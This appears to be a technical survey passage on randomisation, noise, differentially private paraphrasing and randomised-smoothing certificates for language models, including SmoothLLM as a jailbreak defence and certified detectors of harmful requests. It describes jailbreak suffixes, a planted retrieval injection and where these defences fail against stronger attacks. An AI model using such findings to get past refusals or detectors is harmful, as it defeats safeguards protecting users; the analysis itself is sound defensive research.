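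Cen and colleagues also tested altering the text only during training or only during generation, using GPT-2 and WebText and repeating the test 100 times. Neither version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, while altering the text at both stages gave a substantial improvement. A data-processing bound applies to any weights, so altering prompts during generation gives the same guarantee whether or not the model was also trained on altered text. If that guarantee were responsible for the gains, altering the text only during generation should have been enough.

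The type of alteration made little difference. In a separate test with GPT-2 on WebText, the score was about 0.50 without alteration. At an intensity of 0.025, it was 0.66 with synonym replacement, 0.67 with deletion and 0.70 with insertion. Most of the gain was already present at an intensity of 0.0125, which alters an average of only a quarter of a token in a 20-token prompt. The main comparison gives 0.57 for what appears to be the same insertion setting, so scores from different tests may not be comparable.

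Cen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each token depends only on the one before it, so they could compare the learned probabilities with the true ones. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the training data covered most pairs of tokens, and randomising made the estimates worse. With larger vocabularies of up to 800 tokens, randomising reduced the error on pairs missing from the training data. However, they apparently used the true probabilities to choose the substitute "synonyms". If so, the altered training texts contained information about the missing pairs that an ordinary training method does not have.

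A later test by some of the same researchers gave less favourable results. In *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the same kind of word-level alteration with standard training on OPT, Qwen3 and GPT-Neo. Counting the two WikiText datasets once, because their results were identical, there were 15 comparisons. Training with alterations gave worse perplexity in 14 of them, a higher Mauve score in six and a lower one in eight. The models in this test trained only on altered texts, whereas those in the original experiments trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered texts. This may explain some of the difference.

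### Gaussian noise on the embeddings

Replacement treats a synonym and a different country alike. Adding noise to the embeddings gives a bound that takes the distance between words into account. Suppose the program adds an independent random number to every entry of every embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the embeddings of two prompts are a distance d apart, measured over all positions together, the TV between their noisy versions is exactly

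2F(d/(2s)) − 1,

where F is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. This is a special case of a formula that Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give for normal distributions with the same covariance.

The event that best separates the two prompts is that the noisy embeddings lie closer to those of X than to those of X′, and the formula comes from the probability of this event under each prompt. Only noise along the line between the two prompts' embeddings matters, and the boundary lies halfway, at a distance of d/2. The event therefore has probability F(d/(2s)) for X and 1 − F(d/(2s)) for X′, and the difference is the TV. By the data-processing inequality, this TV is also an upper bound on how far the randomised model's predictions can move. The bound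 is 0.95 when d = 4s, 0.68 when d = 2s, 0.38 when d = s, and 0.10 when d = s/4.

If two synonyms are 5 apart and two unrelated words are 39 apart, noise with s = 20 limits the effect of swapping the synonyms to 0.10 and the effect of swapping the unrelated words to 0.67. This is closer to what a user wants than a bound based on Hamming distance, but it assumes that embedding distance matches difference in meaning. That assumption is only partly plausible, because words such as "France" and "Japan" occur in similar sentences and may have similar embeddings.

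Strong protection still requires a great deal of noise. For two tokens that are 39 apart, limiting the effect of a swap to 0.10 requires s of about 156. If the entries of an embedding have a typical size of 1, the noise in each entry would be more than 100 times as large as the entry. At that level, no method, including the model's own computation, could correctly identify which of the two tokens was in the prompt more than 55% of the time. Inserting a token is a problem here too, because d is undefined for prompts of different lengths.

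This bound grows more slowly with the size of the edit than the replacement bound does. Changing k tokens by the same distance multiplies d by √k. Drawing fresh noise for every token of the answer also weakens the bound less than drawing fresh replacements does, because each noisy copy of the prompt reveals only a little of the difference between two prompts, while a single unreplaced token reveals all of it. Over n tokens, the model reads n independent noisy copies, which together act like one noisy prompt with a distance of d√n. If the bound is 0.10 for one token, it is 0.79 for 100 tokens, compared with 0.99997 for replacement.

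### Learned noise

Cen, Gu and colleagues replaced the fixed word-level mechanism with noise that the model learns to shape. Before each token, their method draws a vector of independent normal variables, with 8 entries in the simulations and 64 in the tests on real text. A small neural network takes this vector, the prompt and the text so far, and outputs a matrix that the method adds to the embeddings. The network trains alongside the language model, so the noise can depend on the context.

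This noise generally doesn't give the kind of bound that independent Gaussian noise gives. A 20-token prompt with 768 entries per embedding is a point in 15,360 dimensions, but 64 random numbers can move it in only a few of them. If two prompts are at the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the noise moves them only horizontally, each stays on its own line however strong the noise is, so an observer can always tell them apart. Devroye and colleagues state the general rule that two normal distributions confined to different lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat subspaces have a TV of 1.

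The learned noise is not exactly normal, but for a given prompt the network's output consists of flat pieces with at most 64 dimensions. The noisy versions of two prompts can overlap substantially only if some of these pieces lie in the same flat subspace. This could happen if the network learned to cancel the difference between the prompts, but the training objective does not require it. Without such overlap, the data-processing inequality gives only a bound of 1. The randomised model may still be less sensitive than the original, but that stability would have to come from its weights. Cen, Gu and colleagues prove that their parameter estimates approach suitable values as the training data grow, but this result does not bound the model's sensitivity to the prompt.

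Their method lowered perplexity on text unlike the training data. With OPT, it fell from 604 to 235 on German encyclopedia articles and from 226 to 104 on WebText. On Wikipedia text, however, the Mauve score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 for OPT and from 0.76 to 0.50 for Qwen3. The noise may not be the only cause of the lower perplexity. The method trained a small set of added weights at learning rates 40 to 100 times lower than those of the baselines, which updated all their weights. Its models probably stayed closer to their original versions, and that alone could preserve their ability on German text and code.

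In this study, altering the embeddings only during training gave most of the benefit, while altering them only during generation gave much worse results. The earlier study of inserted synonyms found little benefit from altering the text only during training. In both studies, adding noise only during generation did not improve the results, even though that is the stage where a bound on the randomised model's sensitivity applies.

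Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every entry, on top of the learned noise, would give the method a bound. Let D be the distance between the two prompts' embeddings after the learned noise is added, with the same short random vector used for both. The TV between the randomised model's predictions is then at most the average of 2F(D/(2s)) − 1 over draws of that vector. Because the learned noise depends on the prompt, D can be smaller or larger than the original distance d, so the network could tighten or loosen the bound. A training penalty on D would favour a tighter bound, but it would also make prompts that need different answers harder to tell apart.

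## Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it

Random replacement and noise blur every part of a prompt, whether or not it matters for the answer. A paraphraser could instead remove differences in wording while keeping the meaning. It acts as a perturbation mechanism T(.|X) that draws a paraphrase of the prompt X, and the model reads the paraphrase in place of X. By the data-processing inequality, rewording the prompt can then move the model's next-token distribution by at most the TV between the paraphraser's output distributions for the two wordings.

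### A paraphraser that depends only on meaning

Suppose we divide all prompts into classes by meaning, and the paraphraser draws from one fixed distribution for each class. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" then have the same distribution of paraphrases, so the TV between the model's predictions for the two questions is 0, whatever its weights are. If the program paraphrases the prompt once and generates the whole answer from that paraphrase, the TV between whole answers is also 0.

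Cen and colleagues give this partition as an example of a mechanism that meets their Assumption 2, which requires the mechanism to treat every unseen prompt exactly like some training prompt. Under this assumption, two randomised models that agree on all training prompts also agree on all other prompts (Theorem 4). With meaning classes, the training data need only one prompt from each class. The theorem compares two models on the same prompt rather than one model on different prompts. It also doesn't guarantee that the models are right, since if both give the same wrong answer to a training prompt, they give it to the whole class. The synonym insertion in Cen and colleagues' experiments does not meet the assumption, because it keeps the original words.

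Paraphrasing removes the distinctions between prompts in the same class. If a user asks the model to correct the spelling of a sentence, a paraphraser that removes typos leaves nothing to correct. Requests to count words or match the tone of a message fail in the same way. Larger classes give more stability but lose more information. A prompt put in the wrong class gets the answer to a different question, and the model cannot detect the error if, for example, the paraphraser replaces ibuprofen with paracetamol.

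A small rate of such errors would be tolerable. If the paraphraser puts each of two equivalent prompts in the right class with probability at least 1 − a, their paraphrase distributions share at least 1 − a of their mass, so the TV between them is at most a. With a = 0.05, rewording moves the predictions by at most 0.05, and the predictions stay within 0.05 of those a perfect paraphraser would give. Random replacement can't offer both guarantees at this strength. However, the error rate has to hold for every prompt, not just on average, because a wording that the paraphraser always misplaces gets no protection.

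### Paraphrasers that react to wording

In practice, the paraphraser is also a language model, so its output depends on how the prompt is worded. Small differences at each token accumulate, and two equivalent prompts can have almost no paraphrases in common. The data-processing inequality then gives an upper bound on total variation close to 1. The answers may still be similar, but the paraphraser doesn't guarantee it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes ordinary prompted paraphrasing as having no formal privacy guarantee.

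Repeated paraphrasing might come closer to the ideal. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased texts 15 times in succession and settled into cycles of a few wordings. If every wording of a question led to the same cycle, the original wording would hardly matter. But two wordings may lead to different cycles, and each round adds to the risk of changing the meaning.

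### From differential privacy to total variation

Privacy research has produced paraphrasers with provable guarantees, usually meant to hide who wrote a text, since writing style can identify an author. A paraphraser satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two input texts, any set of outputs is at most exp(ε) times as probable given one text as given the other.

To convert ε into a limit on TV, let P and Q be the probabilities of a set of paraphrases under two prompts. The definition gives P ≤ exp(ε) × Q. Applied to all other paraphrases, it also gives 1 − Q ≤ exp(ε) × (1 − P). Together, these inequalities limit the odds of the set under one prompt to exp(2ε) times its odds under the other. This is the condition from the earlier proof for logit changes, with ε in place of e, so

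TV ≤ tanh(ε/2).

The limit on total variation is 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.9999 for ε = 10. It applies to any two prompts, even ones with different meanings, so a small ε hides whether the prompt asked about France or Japan as thoroughly as it hides the phrasing. With ε = 1, a model that reads the paraphrase can't name the right capital more than 73% of the time for both countries.

Metric differential privacy multiplies ε by the distance between the two texts, so similar texts become harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. This would approximate the ideal paraphraser if the distance measured meaning. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) points out that a common distance measure adds up the differences between embeddings at each position. Moving "today" from the start of a sentence to the end then tends to produce a larger distance in a longer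 sentence, although the change in meaning is equally small.

### A cap from clipped logits

Mattern and colleagues also showed that ordinary sampling from a language model satisfies differential privacy if its logits have a limited range. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write paraphrases. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, which needs no fine-tuning. It prompts an existing model for a paraphrase and clips every logit to a fixed range before sampling.

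Let w be the width of that range and s the paraphraser's temperature. The earlier bound for capped logits, with B = w/2, gives

TV ≤ tanh(w/(2s))

for each token of the paraphrase. Utpala and colleagues prove that ε is at most 2w/s per token, which converts only to the weaker bound tanh(w/s). Clipping is essential to both results. As *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes, raw logits have no theoretical limit. The program must also sample from the whole vocabulary, because a cut-off at the 40 most likely tokens can rule out a token for one prompt and allow it for another.

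With w/s = 0.1, the cap on TV is 0.05 per token, and the coupling argument gives a bound of 0.64 over 20 tokens. KL divergence gives a tighter bound. If the logit changes have range r, KL is at most r²/8 by Hoeffding's lemma. Since r is at most 0.2, KL is at most 0.005 per token and 0.1 over 20 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV to 0.22.

This bound is informative, but the paraphraser then chooses words almost uniformly, since no token is more than 1.11 times as likely as any other. As with capped logits in general, a logit range wide enough for confident predictions brings the bound close to 1.

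Real models have much wider logit ranges. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) reports logits between −95 and 8 for FLAN-T5-large on 100 texts. Clipping to that range at temperature 1 caps total variation only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1. The paper rescales the logits to between 0 and 1 and reports ε = 2 at temperature 1. A model that actually sampled from the rescaled logits could not write sentences, because no token would be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another.

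### Privacy level and text quality

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by running DP-Prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on court cases. An attacker who knew the rest of the document tried to pick each detail, such as a name or date, from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity is for predictions of the original document, and the caps follow from the formula above.

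| Clipping width | Temperature | Cap on TV per token | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.89 | above 100 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.997 | above 100 | 27% |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.4 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 4.3 | 57% |
| No protection | – | 1 | 1.03 | 63% |

At a width of 5, the text was garbled, yet the cap still allowed the next-token distribution to change almost completely at every token. A width of 50 and a temperature of 0.75 gave good paraphrases but little privacy.

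Utpala and colleagues obtained their best results without clipping the logits. With GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, a classifier could tell whether a film review was positive or negative as well from the paraphrase as from the original. The score for identifying the author fell by 46% for an attacker trained on original reviews and by 26% for one trained on paraphrases. Utpala and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds without clipping because logits are always finite in practice, but their possible range is too large to give a useful bound on TV. When they clipped FLAN-T5's logits to the range observed on other reviews, the scores barely changed. With clipping, raising FLAN-T5's temperature from 0.75 to 1.75 lowered the sentiment score from 0.74 to 0.38.

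Mattern and colleagues earlier reported a perplexity of 37 for paraphrases of film reviews at ε = 0.05, compared with 44.5 for the originals. This looks much better than the theory allows. With logits between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 20, GPT-2 would produce nearly random tokens, and even the word-replacement methods in the same comparison had perplexities of up to about 5,000. The logits were therefore probably not limited to that range when the model wrote these texts.

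Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested six rewriting methods by asking a language model which of two texts a rewrite came from. If the model is right with probability p, the average TV between the two rewrite distributions is at least 2p − 1. DP-Prompt's rewrites became easier to trace as ε increased. For one short review, it produced a string of unrelated words at ε = 10 per token, where the TV cap is 0.987. At ε = 1,000, it copied the review, changing only capital letters to lower case. A stable model needs a rewrite that keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and neither output does both.

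DP-BART, another of the six, adds noise once to a vector that represents the whole text, so its guarantee doesn't weaken with every token. The guesser did little better than chance on DP-BART's rewrites, even at ε = 2,500. But when Li and colleagues compared the vectors before and after adding noise, they could identify the source almost every time. The decoder, which turns the vector back into text, lost that information and often produced generic text unrelated to the source.

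In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026) surveyed 294 people about rewrites from three methods, including DP-Prompt at ε between 50 and 75, and concluded that such text is generally not acceptable to readers. Even at ε = 50 per token, the cap on total variation is within 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Training DP-BART's decoder on the participants' preferences made its text more coherent without reducing measured privacy. The training also leaves the formal guarantee unchanged, because the decoder only processes a vector that already contains the noise.

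Prompted anonymisers without a privacy guarantee can do better in practice than DP-Prompt. On one dataset in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), a model with an optimised prompt scored 98.0 for privacy and 79.3 for utility, while DP-Prompt scored at most 84.2 and 49.1.

### Limiting the influence of selected words

Protecting only part of a prompt reduces its usefulness less than protecting all of it. *DP-IPI* (2026) found that rewriting only the passages that could identify a patient left clinical texts about as useful as the originals.

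Thareja and colleagues' own method, DP-Fusion, runs the model with and without the tagged words and mixes the two next-token distributions. It chooses the mixture so that a divergence related to KL, measured from the version without those words, stays below a limit. With a limit of 0.01, the TV from that version is at most 0.07 per token, by Pinsker's inequality. The next-token distributions for two documents of equal length that differ only in tagged words are therefore at most 0.14 apart. Perplexity was 1.46, the same as for removing the tagged words, and the attacker succeeded 26% of the time. Over a whole document, however, the reported ε of 16 to 66 gives an upper bound on TV of at least 0.9999998.

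DP-Fusion can also limit the influence of an untrusted passage. Thareja and colleagues planted an attack in a document that the model retrieved. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time without protection, but never succeeded at three of the DP-Fusion settings they tested. Rewording the untagged part of a prompt can still change the answer completely.

*InvisibleInk* (2025) clips the difference between the logits with and without private text, rather than the logits themselves. A threshold of about 1 left more than 95% of the logits unchanged. At temperature 1, a threshold of 1 limits the TV between the next-token distributions for two private texts to tanh(1), or 0.76. If the method averages the clipped logits over ten texts, changing one text moves the distribution by at most 0.10. These bounds are much tighter than those from clipping the full logits to a usable range, but the method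 needs a common version of the prompt without the text being varied.

### Paraphrasing to make answers more stable

There is little direct evidence that paraphrasing makes answers more stable. The privacy studies test whether a paraphrase hides its source, not whether a model answers two paraphrased prompts similarly.

*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses paraphrases to make a model's answers more consistent. The model answers several paraphrases of a question and shortens the answers to one or two words. For each paraphrase, it then chooses the best answer from the resulting list. The short list is meant to reduce contradictions and help the model compare alternatives. If the model picks the same wrong option every time, its answers become consistent without becoming correct. The method also does not bound TV, because two wordings of the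 original question can lead to different lists.

Ordinary paraphrasing may reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did for most models in Brittlebench. With random paraphrasing, the same prompt can also get different answers on different runs, as happened in the survey-question test.

Greedy decoding in the paraphraser removes this variation, so each prompt has a single paraphrase. The TV between the answer distributions for two wordings is then 0 if they share a paraphrase and can be as high as 1 if they don't. The average TV over a set of equivalent pairs is therefore at most the share of pairs with different paraphrases. If 60% of pairs had identical paraphrases, for example, the average would be at most 0.40. Measuring this share doesn't require running the main model, but accuracy needs a separate test.

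## Voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt

Some systems must decide how to handle a prompt, such as whether to refuse a request. TV limits how far an edit can move the probability of a refusal, so a bound on TV can guarantee that the edit will not reverse the decision.

### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose a program makes one randomly altered copy of a request and a model answers it. Let p be the probability that the model refuses when the copy comes from the original request, and let t be the total variation distance between the distributions of altered copies for the original request and for an edited one. By the data-processing inequality, the model refuses an altered copy of the edited request with probability at least p − t.

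One copy may give an unlucky result, so the program can make many copies and refuse if the model refuses more than half of them. With enough copies, the vote almost always ends in refusal if the probability of refusing a single copy is above one half. An edit therefore can't reverse the decision if p − t > ½. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate and call the largest number of changes it covers the certified radius.

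If each token is randomly replaced with probability b, then t is at most 1 − b^k when k tokens change, by the earlier coupling argument. The table gives the guaranteed probability that the model refuses a single copy when p = 0.95.

| Changed tokens | b = 0.9 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0 |

The certificate covers up to five changed tokens at b = 0.9 but none at b = 0.5. A higher p would not help at b = 0.5, because a single change already gives t = 0.5. Near the limit, the vote also needs many copies to be reliable. With five changed tokens, the guaranteed chance of a refusal vote is about 61% with 11 copies and 99.5% with 1,001.

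At b = 0.9, it is hard for a model to reach a refusal rate of 0.95 by recognizing harmful content alone. The program replaces every token of a 20-token request in 12% of copies, and these copies look the same whether the request was harmful or harmless. To refuse 95% of all copies, the model has to refuse more than half of these fully replaced copies, so it will also refuse many copies of harmless requests.

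### Randomised smoothing for images

The method comes from image classification. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel and returned the class that a classifier chose most often for the noisy copies. They proved that, for any classifier with two classes, the returned class cannot change if the image moves by less than s × F⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that a noisy copy receives that class and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

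For p = 0.95, this radius is 1.64 × s, while the condition p − t > ½ gives only 1.20 × s. The first radius is larger because, under Gaussian noise, the probability of an event that starts at 0.95 can't fall by the full TV. At a distance of 1.20 × s, the TV is 0.45, but that probability falls by at most 0.28.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 67% for the smaller radius and 44% for the larger. A radius of 1 allows a change that turns one black pixel white or alters 100 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range.

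Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. It takes many copies because p has to be estimated from samples. If all n copies give the same answer, one can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.95 takes 59 unanimous copies, and at b = 0.9 that bound covers five changed tokens. Ten unanimous copies show only that p is at least 0.74, which covers two.

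Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the program gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. Certification usually takes tens of thousands of runs per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which reduces that number nearly tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with calculation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that generate text about images. It does this by classifying their outputs, but its certificates cover only changes to the image.

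### Versions for text

For text, the type of random alteration determines which edits a certificate covers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced words with random synonyms and certified classifiers of film and product reviews against any synonym substitution. If two synonyms have the same set of possible replacements, t is 0, as it is with a paraphraser that depends only on meaning. The certificate does not cover replacing a word with one outside the synonym list.

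Masking blanks out randomly chosen words, and its certificates cover a limited number of replaced words, whatever the new words are. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to systems that rank search results and relies on the low chance that all the altered words remain visible. *RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes parts of the input at random, which avoids the trouble masking and replacement have with insertions. Its certificates are in edit distance, so they cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

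All these methods have to run the model many times. *CluCERT* (2025), which masks words in prompts and substitutes similar ones, cites the heavy computation required by earlier text methods as one of its motivations.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a chatbot's answers, as a defense against attacks in which an added string of characters makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a separate test marks each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority group.

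Robey and colleagues tested altering 5% to 20% of the characters (q) in 2 to 10 copies (N). Without a defence, the main attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open-weight models. With swapped characters and more than six copies, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. With two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, it succeeded 13.9% of the time on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Against an attack written in ordinary language, the defence cut the success rate only about twofold for Vicuna and GPT-4, but 29-fold for GPT-3.5.

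N copies require N times as many model calls, and the altered prompts also make ordinary answers worse. With q = 5% and N = 20, accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Larger values of q generally reduce accuracy further. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses paraphrases and similar rewrites to limit this loss. However, most such defences for text generation need a second language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts, according to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025). The second model adds computation and also needs defending.

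To preserve the quality of ordinary answers, Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt if at least one altered copy produces a harmless answer. This variant matched the undefended model on a test of instruction-following. As described, the rule would undo the defence, because an attack that fails on the altered copies would still get the model's answer to the original prompt. Robey and colleagues report about the same protection as without the change, so the version they tested probably differed from the description.

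A defense that stops most attacks in tests may still fail against stronger ones. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack, and three models defended by SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68% of harmful requests. They consider even these figures too optimistic, because the defense's randomness can make successful attacks harder to find without removing them.

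### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee

A TV bound can't explain SmoothLLM's results. If the program replaces 10% of the characters, a changed character survives in 90% of copies, so t is 0.9 for a single change and p − t is at most 0.1. In the Llama 2 experiments, the added strings averaged 95 characters. With p = 0.95, the bound would cover 95 changed characters only if the program replaced more than 99.3% of the prompt.

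Robey and colleagues' guarantee instead assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. The probability that one copy is harmless, a, is then the chance that the alterations change at least k characters of the string. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(N − j),

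where j runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if a = 0.8, but only 37% of the time if a = 0.4. Voting thus strengthens a defence that usually works on a single copy and weakens one that usually fails.

The p − t guarantee covers every edit of up to k tokens, but the SmoothLLM formula covers only strings that satisfy the assumption. The operator can't check in advance whether an unknown string will satisfy it.

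### Tests of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, using versions with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For swapped characters on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

0.292 × exp(−0.376 × k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attempts succeed however many characters change.

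They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which a string with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. The lower bound on a is then (1 − ε) times the chance that at least k alterations fall within the string. In their example, an operator wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05, for which the curve gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string and 10% of characters altered, a is at least about 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, for which the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%. Two copies would also meet the target, since a tie counts as a success.

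The calculation has a gap because the new assumption applies to each string separately, while the curve averages over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every alteration and the rest survive none. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the strings that survive work on all ten copies, so the defence fails against 5% of strings no matter how many copies it uses. Fitting the curve separately for each string would show whether this happens. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also note that the curve needs refitting for each combination of model and attack, and that attacks based on meaning survive more alterations.

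Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) tested newer models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, on 100 prompts whose harm lies in the meaning of the whole text. Changing a few characters rarely changes that meaning, so the vote mostly matches the undefended model's decision. The average attack success rate over six models was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On one model, Phi-4, the rate was 24% without a defence and 38% with SmoothLLM, but one increase of this size could be due to chance because 30 combinations of model and defence were tested. The best of the five defences for single prompts lowered the average by only 2.7 percentage points. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

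### Certificates for a detector of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues certified a detector against every edit within a radius. The detector is a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful, and they averaged its output over randomly altered copies of the request. For masking, they derived the same guarantee, p − (1 − b^k), and proved that no better one is possible when only p is known about the detector. Random replacement gives a guarantee at least as good for the same p, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

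On 50 harmful requests, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 3.84 characters with random character changes, as in SmoothLLM. These certificates used b = 0.1, so t is 0.9 for a single changed token, and a majority vote could not certify anything. Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold at 0.000046, so a request counts as harmful if the detector flags more than about one copy in 22,000. In a sensitivity check, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

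Such a low threshold makes false alarms a concern. Chen and colleagues chose it by running the detector on harmless prompts but did not estimate the false-alarm rate on separate ones. Each certificate also takes a lot of computation because it uses 1,000,000 copies. Using 10,000 would have reduced the average radius for random replacement from 1.63 to 1.37 in the configurations they checked.

They also explain why higher thresholds are so hard to meet. Suppose that K tokens carry the harmful meaning, and that a request is no longer harmful once all of them are gone. The alteration removes all K with probability b^K, so a detector that responds only to harmful content has a p of at most 1 − b^K. Combining this with the certificate gives a guaranteed probability of at most

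b^k − b^K

after k changes. For k = 1, this expression can exceed one half only if K is at least 5. By Chen and colleagues' own annotation, K averaged about 3.1 in their requests. For a typical request in this set, a majority vote by such a detector therefore can't certify even one changed token at any value of b.

Longer requests allow larger radii if they repeat the important words. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average radius for Llama-3-8B at b = 0.25 rose from 1.06 to 6.62 tokens.

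### Keeping a random subset of the tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) reports much larger radii. The method randomly selects a fixed share of the request's tokens to keep and prevents the model from attending to the rest. Cheng, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. When the method kept 70% of the tokens, one attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

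The certified radii, however, rest on an error. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the changed tokens, so that t is at most 1 − ρ. The proof correctly requires the lead of refusals over other answers, 2p − 1, to exceed 2(1 − ρ), or equivalently p − t > ½ when t = 1 − ρ. The theorem and the algorithm only require the lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, or p − t > 0 for the same t, which guarantees that some refusals remain but not that they win the vote.

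The last column of the table gives the largest radius the proof allows, even if the model refuses every copy of the original request. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

| Share of tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
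| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, but the corrected certificate covers no edits at that setting. To cover six changed tokens, the method can keep only 10%, and accuracy is then not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Certification used 100,000 copies per prompt and about 450 GPU-hours in total. The measured fall in attack success does not depend on the theorem, so the method may still be a useful defence without a certificate.

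### Edits and errors outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the kind of edit it was proved for. A synonym certificate does not cover an added sentence, and a certificate for replaced tokens does not cover an extra word at the start. Rewording a whole request usually changes more tokens than any of the radii above allow, even if the meaning stays the same. *Position* (2025) makes the general point that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

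A decision can also be stable and wrong. A model that refuses everything has p = 1 for every request, and no edit can change its decision. If a system refuses a harmless medical question with p = 0.95, that mistake gets the same certificate as a correct refusal with the same p. Image researchers count a certificate in their statistics only if the certified answer is correct, but an operator who receives a new request doesn't know the correct answer.

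Some edits should change the decision. If two words make a request harmful, replacing both can make it harmless, but a detector that flags the original with a certified radius of two or more must also flag the harmless version. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which edits could occur only after the first ten tokens. The average radius for random replacement rose from 3.72 tokens at b = 0.1 to 11.47 at b = 0.5, and became infinite at b = 1, where the program replaces every token after the tenth. The detector then cannot respond to anything the user writes there, whether it makes the request more harmful or less.

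The certificate also covers only the decision, not the text of the answer. A system that answers both a question and its reworded version satisfies the certificate even if one answer is right and the other wrong.
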